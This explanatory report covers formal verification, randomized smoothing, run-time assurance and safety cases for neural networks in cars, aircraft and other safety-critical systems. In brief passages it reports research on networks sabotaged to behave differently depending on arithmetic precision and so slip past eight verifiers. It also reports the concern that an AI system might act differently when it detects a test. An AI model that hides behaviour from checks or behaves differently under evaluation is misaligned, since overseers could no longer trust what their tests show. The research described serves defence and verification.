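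Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of these combinations. It looks for an input that breaks the property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. As the program narrows the possible range of each ReLU, many turn out to be always on or always off. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

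If no input can break the property, the property holds. The table gives seven of the ten properties that the researchers checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
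| Intruder directly ahead: the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

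Reluplex proved the other three properties, each for one network, with each proof taking 6 to 50 hours. The completed checks took about ten days in total.

The two properties about an intruder directly ahead rule out misses in those situations, and the property about strong turns at a large vertical separation would have ruled out one kind of false alarm. A proof can therefore cover misses, the more harmful error, without covering false alarms.

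A counterexample proves only that a network violates its specification, and somebody still has to decide which of the two to change. The researchers later decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may continue to do so when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table, simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

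Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness to small changes in an input. The time required grew quickly with the size of the change. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 made a difference took six seconds, and proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from graphics processors, but much comes from better bounds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds and adjustable slopes with branch and bound.

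The competition has also grown. The main part of the 2025 contest had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show that progress has been uneven.

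| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN easily solved 18 problems on the largest network, although some of these problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer set also excludes images that a simple method could verify and images for which its designers found a counterexample. Because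 the problems were deliberately chosen, the percentages don't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a company's own network.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying. Two of the three networks classified over 95% of German test signs correctly. Yet in 36 of 45 checks, α,β-CROWN found a change within the permitted size that altered the network's classification, and no tool proved robustness in the other nine. The permitted changes ranged from 1 to 15 units per colour value, so some checks were much easier to pass than others.

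A verifier can itself contain bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The organisers could have shown a proof to be false only if another tool had found a counterexample, and the designers had already excluded most images where that was likely. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems, so its perfect result needs confirmation.

To catch false proofs, some problem sets include networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. On 60 such problems, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. The organisers count wrong verdicts together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty means a false proof. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received no penalties in the main contest, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI programming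 assistant. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would be to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. People would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a weaker guarantee but works with networks that exact methods cannot handle. Instead of analysing the inside of a network, developers run it many times on copies of an image with random noise added, and use the most common verdict. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

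$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(f(x+\delta) = k\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\delta$ is noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, added separately to each colour value. A small change to $x$ can only slightly change the probability of each verdict. If one verdict is far ahead, the change can't overturn it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use a result from 2019 that makes this exact. If the leading verdict has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than

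$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can alter the smoothed verdict. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

With two possible verdicts, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The least robust classifier with a given $p_A$ has a flat boundary between the two verdicts. If the image lies a distance $d$ from that boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p_A$ gives $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so an attacker has to move the image at least that far before the other verdict becomes more common.

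Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image trigger an alarm. By the rule of three, the true probability of an alarm is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all trigger an alarm, the radius is about 2.01. Each decision then requires 100,000 runs of the network, which is difficult in a moving car.

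The certificate holds only with high probability, but unlike conformal risk control or a road test, it doesn't require developers to assume that future hazards will resemble past ones. The uncertainty comes from sampling random noise, which the developers generate themselves from a known distribution. The 95% confidence level applies to each image separately. If developers certify 1,000 images, up to 50 of the certificates could be wrong on average, so they need a stricter level when they certify many.

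The radius is also small in everyday terms. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel image alters each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

### More protection against the costlier mistake

The standard radius protects against every change in the predicted class, including harmless ones. Xin and colleagues instead start from a table of how harmful it is to mistake each class for another. They replace $p_B$ with the probability of the most likely class that would be a harmful mistake.

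Suppose a detector with $\sigma = 0.5$ labels 70% of the noisy copies of an image "pedestrian", 25% "cyclist" and 5% "empty road". The standard radius is about 0.30, because a larger change to the image might change the label to "cyclist". If a car would brake for either a pedestrian or a cyclist, only "empty road" is a dangerous mistake, and the radius for that mistake is about 0.54, almost twice as large. Both radii assume the probabilities are known exactly, and estimating them by sampling would make the radii slightly smaller.

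This gain disappears when there are only two classes, since the runner-up is then always the costly verdict. The researchers therefore changed the training too, adding a penalty that is larger when a costly mistake has a small radius. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with one of the ten classes chosen as sensitive, their method certified 54.8% of the images in that class against changes of up to 0.5, while the best method without costs certified 27.3%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A simpler method, giving the sensitive class more weight during an existing form of robust training, achieved most of the improvement, certifying 53.5%.

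They also tried photographs of skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their method certified 34.4% of the sensitive images, apparently the malignant ones, compared with 21.7% for the next best. Certifying that a verdict is stable is useful only if the verdict is correct, and the method's recall on unaltered images was only 41.3%, so it missed more than half of the malignant lesions. The training method SmoothMix had almost the same accuracy (83.1% against 83.2%) but found only 0.8% of the malignant lesions.

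### A pedestrian has no formula

The most serious objection to these proofs is that engineers can specify "intruder directly ahead" with a few numbers but have no formula for a pedestrian. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore cover only small changes to images that people have already labelled. Proofs for 10,000 photographs cover small changes to each of them, and a photograph of a different child in different clothes will almost certainly fall outside what they cover.

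The regions can be extremely small. In one of the competition's problem sets, the changes represent camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that 93 of 100 verdicts would stay the same under these changes and found counterexamples for six. Those six are hard to interpret because the specification allows each pixel to vary independently within a range, so it includes images that no camera movement would produce.

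Local proofs are still useful because they rule out deliberate attacks up to a certain size and can address the specific error that matters. The competition's property for a simplified version of the object detector YOLO requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object under any change to the image within the limit. Proving this property rules out misses near a known image, and α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases.

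A second network can also replace the missing formula. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a generator that produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. They connected the generator to the steering network and verified the two together, so that $X$ is a range of positions and headings instead of a range of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. The proofs cover a much more meaningful set, but they apply only to images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at sunset, for example.

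Developers can also report the share of test images for which they have a proof. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier proved that for 66.0% of all the test images, the classification was both correct and robust to changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. But using the 66.0% to predict performance on new images requires assuming that they resemble the test images, and a proof was supposed to avoid that usual assumption.

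### Networks too large for exact methods

The second objection is that exact methods can't handle the largest models. The 138-million-parameter image classifier is small beside a modern language model, and the competition's transformers were small, simplified versions with two or three layers. Faster computers will help, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided.

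Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to keep its bounds tight, but this reduces accuracy. With the same type of network on CIFAR-10, training for robustness to changes of 8 levels instead of 2 lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%. Verification can remain slow even after such training. Across six specially trained networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, and for one network it failed on 14%.

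For larger networks, developers can use smoothing or other statistical methods. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, include a version of conformal prediction that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Many safety-critical functions don't need a large network. ACAS Xu could use networks with 13,000 parameters each because its designers gave them five meaningful numbers as input instead of an image. But if another network estimates those numbers from camera images, the proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

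### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network as a mathematical function of real numbers. The network on a vehicle runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the answer. In the common 64-bit format, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ exactly, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Graphics processors often reorder additions to save time, and the order can vary between runs.

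Szász and colleagues showed that a network's designer could exploit this by building networks that behaved normally in one computing environment and gave wrong answers in another. One of their networks, a classifier of handwritten digits, was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. The researchers tested eight well-known verifiers, including an earlier version of the CROWN method that won in 2026. All eight failed to detect behaviour that depended on numerical precision, and all failed the hardest test involving the order of operations. The order-of-operations result is less alarming because the hidden behaviour in that test never appeared in any of the eight environments they tried, although a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

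These networks were sabotaged, and rounding is much less likely to overturn a proof about a network that hasn't been. In the two-ReLU example, the true maximum is 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, so a rounding error in the seventh decimal place makes no difference. If the limit were exactly 0.5, the same error could break the property. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a margin at the output, but this doesn't protect against a supplier who has hidden a fault inside the network.

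The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce errors. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point numbers and that their checks on its rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Later tools often control these errors, but that makes them sound only for the network as a mathematical function. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, it still earns points but can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

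Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations on the vehicle and then calculating bounds for exactly that sequence, though they don't offer a verifier that solves the deployment problem. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error. Either way, the engineers would have to verify the network again after changing the processor or the software library, even if they hadn't changed the network's parameters.

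## Guarantees for the whole system

Engineers who can't prove enough about a neural network can still prove safety properties of the machine it controls. They leave the network unverified and add a simple backup that takes over before the network can do harm. The proof covers the backup and the rule for switching to it, so it still holds after they retrain or replace the network.

### Switching while there is still time

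Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. The classic design, the *Simplex architecture*, has three parts. A learned controller runs the machine in normal use. A fallback controller is simple enough to verify and does little except keep the machine safe. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe, and switches control to it before it loses that ability.

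Call a state *recoverable* if the fallback controller, taking over in that state, would keep the machine safe from then on. The proof has three steps:

1. The machine starts in a recoverable state.
2. The monitor passes on a command from the learned controller only if every state that could result by the next check is also recoverable.
3. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over, and from a recoverable state it keeps the machine safe.

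The machine therefore stays safe however bad the learned controller's commands are. It is hard to work out every state that could result. Engineers do this with reachability analysis, the method that Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016. They can rarely calculate the exact set of states, so they use a larger one that certainly contains it. This keeps the proof valid, but the monitor sometimes switches unnecessarily.

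Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², and the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, during which the car holds its speed. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and deceleration $a$, the distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.2 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 \text{ m}$$

The car must start braking with about 21.75 m left. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to switch slightly earlier, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could be 1.5 m closer and moving at 15.3 m/s by the next check, so the monitor must switch once less than about 24.1 m is left.

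The proof assumes that the brakes work as described and that the monitor receives the right distance. The table shows what happens to the car at 15 m/s if one of these assumptions fails.

| Situation | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Fallback controller acts at 21.75 m and everything works | No impact |
| Detector first reports the obstacle at 15 m | 9 m/s |
| Wet road allows only 3 m/s² of braking | 10.6 m/s |
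| Detector never reports the obstacle | 15 m/s |

In the last case the monitor calculates that the road is clear and leaves the learned controller in charge. The proof is valid, but it applies to a road without the obstacle. If the detector misses 5% of obstacles, as system B did in its test, the proof guarantees only that the car will stop for the other 95%.

Even that is too optimistic, because a late detection now counts as a miss. The relevant miss rate is the share of obstacles that the detector has not reported by the time the car needs to brake. At 30 m/s, the car needs to brake 81 m before the obstacle, and at that distance a pedestrian takes up far fewer pixels than at closer range.

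False alarms also matter because a phantom obstacle triggers the fallback controller just as a real one does. Hard braking is safe only if the driver behind can stop too, which a proof about the road ahead doesn't establish. Cautious assumptions about the road surface can also cause needless braking. If designers always assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s², the car brakes 40.5 m from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

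### An automatic pull-up for fighter jets

The US Air Force has used this approach on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose the room it needs for the manoeuvre, the system takes control from the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a trainee who had passed out in a hard turn, and the air force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

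The main controller here is a person, but the switching rule works the same way as it would for a neural network. The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The system also doesn't have to detect the ground, because the terrain is already on its map, but it can't protect the pilot from anything the map leaves out. The rescues are good evidence that the system works, but calculating its miss rate also requires knowing how many times it should have acted.

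Run-time assurance also requires that the learned controller can't interfere with the monitor. If both run on the same computer, a fault in one could corrupt the other's memory. DARPA, the US defence research agency, worked on this kind of problem in its HACMS programme. According to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, HACMS produced formally verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. One component was seL4, an operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code had taken about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate, engineers can verify a monitor and a fallback controller, but not all the software in a car.

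### Shielding a system that is still learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may make its worst mistakes during training. A *shield* blocks unsafe actions, either by removing them from the agent's options before it chooses or by replacing an unsafe choice afterwards. A Simplex monitor usually hands over control for a whole manoeuvre, while a shield changes a single action and lets the agent continue.

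Engineers calculate a shield from a model of the surroundings. Suppose a robot moves along a track of cells that ends at a ledge. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it then moves at the new speed. The engineers start with every state (position and speed) in which the robot is on the track. They remove any state from which every action leads to a fall or to a state they have already removed, and repeat this until no such states remain.

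If the robot has no cells left and a speed of 2, slowing to 1 still takes it over the ledge, so the first pass removes that state. If it has two cells left and a speed of 3, slowing to 2 puts it in the state the first pass removed, so the second pass removes this state too. With three cells left and a speed of 3, it can still stop, so that state remains. The shield allows only actions that lead to one of the remaining states.

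The method needs a model of the track but not of the agent. However, each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states, so exact calculations soon become too large. An agent that trains behind a shield may also never learn that ledges are dangerous, because it never falls off one. If developers then remove the shield to save computing time, the robot could drive off a ledge.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

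The braking proof combines a formula for how the car moves, a requirement that the car never touches the obstacle, and an argument that the requirement always holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same combination for AI systems in general, including very capable ones, and calls the three parts a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, the verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

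A guarantee for the whole system requires a world model, a mathematical account of what happens after the network produces an output. With a proof about the network alone, engineers can show only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, not that nobody gets hurt.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than proofs, since engineers also test materials and add large safety margins.

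They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Judgements by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
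| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI writes and people audit in full | Automated search that also uses internal states |
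| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

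Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 10 proof that uses a level 1 simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

The scale for world models also rates hand-built models too highly. Dalrymple and colleagues place them at level 4 or 5, and mention models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The braking formula is a hand-built model, but its figure of 6 m/s² comes from a road measurement rather than from fundamental physics, so level 3 would be a fairer rating.

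Dalrymple and colleagues also propose run-time assurance. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system with a shorter list of safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme is due to close at the end of 2027, according to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*.

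The first plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help check other AI systems against world models and specifications. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. One strand would develop the mathematical tools. A second would develop the machine learning, and ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do this. A third would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had joined the applications strand.

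ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the physical applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide AI than general access through a chat interface, on the hypothesis that the riskiest models might not become openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann says international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

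By December 2026 the main application was cybersecurity. ARIA was funding eight projects with a total of £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects included work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on probability, logic and ways of describing systems, some finished and others still running. In one applied project, a team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began testing tools with industrial partners. ARIA's programme page does not yet report a learned controller running a physical system under a proven guarantee.

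ARIA's stated reasons for changing direction were the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not a failure of the mathematics. Still, the programme has moved from power grids and clinical trials to software, where specifications are easier to write and the world model can be much smaller. Success there would be valuable, but it would be little evidence of whether the original plan could have worked. The May 2026 plan keeps physical systems as a later goal. One design that Ammann describes has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which is the Simplex architecture again.

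### The world model as an empirical claim

Critics mainly object that a proof can't be more reliable than the world model it assumes, and nobody can prove that a world model is true. Andrew Dickson argued this in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology don't provide complete rules for the situations people worry about, and even with those rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

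A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, intended as a reply to this kind of objection, also shows how serious it is. They suggest including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose a controller takes ten steps a second and its model is wrong once in a million steps. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guarantee is only 96.5%. The target for airliners is no more than one failure in a billion hours, and guaranteeing that would require a per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ below about 3 in 100 trillion. Confirming such a rate from data alone would take 3 billion hours without a model error, which is no less than testing the finished system would take without any proof.

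This is a worst case, because most errors in a model do no harm. Engineers can also build in a margin, such as assuming 5 m/s² of braking when the brakes reliably deliver 7. And they already know a lot about brakes from physics and decades of use, so they don't have to gather all their evidence from scratch.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can inspect explicit assumptions and use a monitor to check them. But a road test requires fewer assumptions. It requires that future roads resemble the ones in the test, while a proof also requires that someone has described those roads correctly.

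Their most ambitious reply is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, including ones the modellers never considered, whereas an AI carrying out a dangerous plan needs only one route to work once and can correct its mistakes along the way.

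The further ahead a world model has to predict, the harder it is to get right. If an error in the measured state doubles every second, one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds. The car in the braking example stops in 2.7 seconds, so its world model has to be right only for that long. A model that predicts the effects of a new drug or an economic policy has to be right for years.

### Harm has no formula

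A specification can also leave out a type of harm, and better proofs won't reveal the omission. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can specify a measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a substitute that normally matches people's judgement may stop doing so once a system optimises for that substitute (Goodhart's law).

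A specification can instead be too strict. Researchers have proposed forbidding an AI from having any incentive to influence the outside world. This could prevent a great deal of harm, but it could also prevent the AI from doing most of what people want it to do.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. This is a fair reply to people who train systems on a numerical reward, but a less convincing one to people who rely on testing, because human judges can recognise many harms that they couldn't define in advance.

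Engineers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they can't specify it for one of the parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easy to state in terms of positions. But proving that the car meets this specification still requires a bound on how often the camera system fails to detect someone, and that bound has to come from data.

### People inside the model

People are the hardest things to model, particularly because they react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine earlier safety tests. This change would also undermine a world model based on how people drove before.

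In their solution, the world model contains a set of possible behaviours rather than a prediction of what a person will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every one of them. When a car passes a row of parked vehicles, one possible behaviour is that a person steps out. To be certain of stopping for someone who appears 10 m ahead, the car from the braking example can't drive faster than about 35 km/h. If the person could appear 3 m ahead, the limit is about 18 km/h.

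Human drivers routinely go faster than that because they assume that people rarely step out without looking. A designer can make the same assumption by leaving that behaviour out of the model, but then the guarantee depends on an empirical claim about pedestrians. The designer has to choose between a slow car with a strong guarantee and a faster one whose guarantee may be false. For a system that advises millions of people, if the set of modelled behaviours included everything they might do with the advice, the system could safely tell them very little.

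### Cheaper proofs, and what they leave to people

Proponents have been most clearly right that AI could reduce the cost of proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted in 2024 that it could take over much of the specialised work. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, cited by SoTA Letters, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

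Anthropic's result is the company's own account, and the Signal figures are second-hand, but proofs are clearly becoming less expensive. This trend removes one of the critics' practical arguments, that proofs are too expensive for most real software. An AI also doesn't have to be trustworthy to write a proof, as long as a separate program checks it.

Even with cheaper proofs, someone still has to write the specification, and a verified program may behave unexpectedly once people use it, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. According to Inc. Russia, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis said his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the code by testing. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run a verification company, warned that letting AI write the specifications as well could give developers a false sense of security.

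### Where each argument fits

The proponents' case is strongest for software and digital hardware. A claim such as "no input makes this program write outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, and the world model is mainly a description of the processor. The critics are right that hardware can fail and that attackers may use a route the specification omits, but engineers can describe most of what the proof depends on.

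Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest devices with a narrow purpose, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens. A proof could work well for a fixed list of sequences, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. The guarantee would therefore be weakest against an attacker who designs something new.

Machines with well-understood physics and a safe state they can reach are the next best case. The F-16's pull-up works because the manoeuvre is short, the ground doesn't move and the map is accurate. A power grid also has well-understood equations, but no equivalent of pulling up, because cutting power to a city is itself dangerous.

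The critics' case is strongest for open-ended systems that affect people over a long time. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model describes the human body and whose specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment. Nobody has a model of the body that is nearly accurate enough for a guarantee, and "precise" and "effective" still need definitions. Developers of a diagnostic system would do better to measure its misses and false alarms on real patients, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

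A self-driving car needs evidence from both proof and measurement. Engineers can prove that a car travelling at 15 m/s on a road with enough grip will stop for every stationary obstacle its detector reports at least 21.75 m away. They have to measure how many obstacles the detector reports by that distance and how often the road has enough grip.

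## From a tolerable accident rate to a safety case

Showing that a car is safe takes more than a proof about the brakes and a measured miss rate for the detector. Engineers must also explain how these fit together and what else must be true. In many safety-critical industries, they do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting.

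A safety case argues for a top-level claim, such as "this automatic brake is safe enough for town driving at up to 50 km/h". The engineers split it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, which might be a test result, a proof, an inspection or a record of how the developers worked. They also have to argue that the smaller claims together establish the top-level one.

A miss rate of 5% can be evidence for one of the smaller claims, but how many people get hurt also depends on how often the detector is needed. Suppose the brake has to act only when the driver overlooks an obstacle, which happens once in 100,000 miles. With a miss rate of 5%, the car hits something about once in 2 million miles. If the highest tolerable rate is once in 10 million miles, the miss rate can be at most 1%. For a driverless car that meets an obstacle every 100 miles, the same tolerable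 rate requires a miss rate of at most one in 100,000.

To apply the test result to the car on the road, the engineers also have to show that the test hazards resembled real ones, that the labels were right, and that nobody has changed the software or the threshold since the test. They need a separate argument that needless braking won't cause crashes.

A safety case can be ruined because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

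### From a failure budget to a miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how engineers might get from a tolerable failure rate to a requirement for a neural network. Pai, who works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a system that helps pilots on the ground. A camera films the view ahead while the aircraft taxis, and a network looks for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If it finds one, the system alerts the crew. (The full design can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that out.)

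Pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failed alert as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide the allowed failure rate among a system's parts using a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an unwanted event. An earlier assessment of the same system allocated 4 failures per 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the target becomes 2 failures per 10,000 taxi operations.

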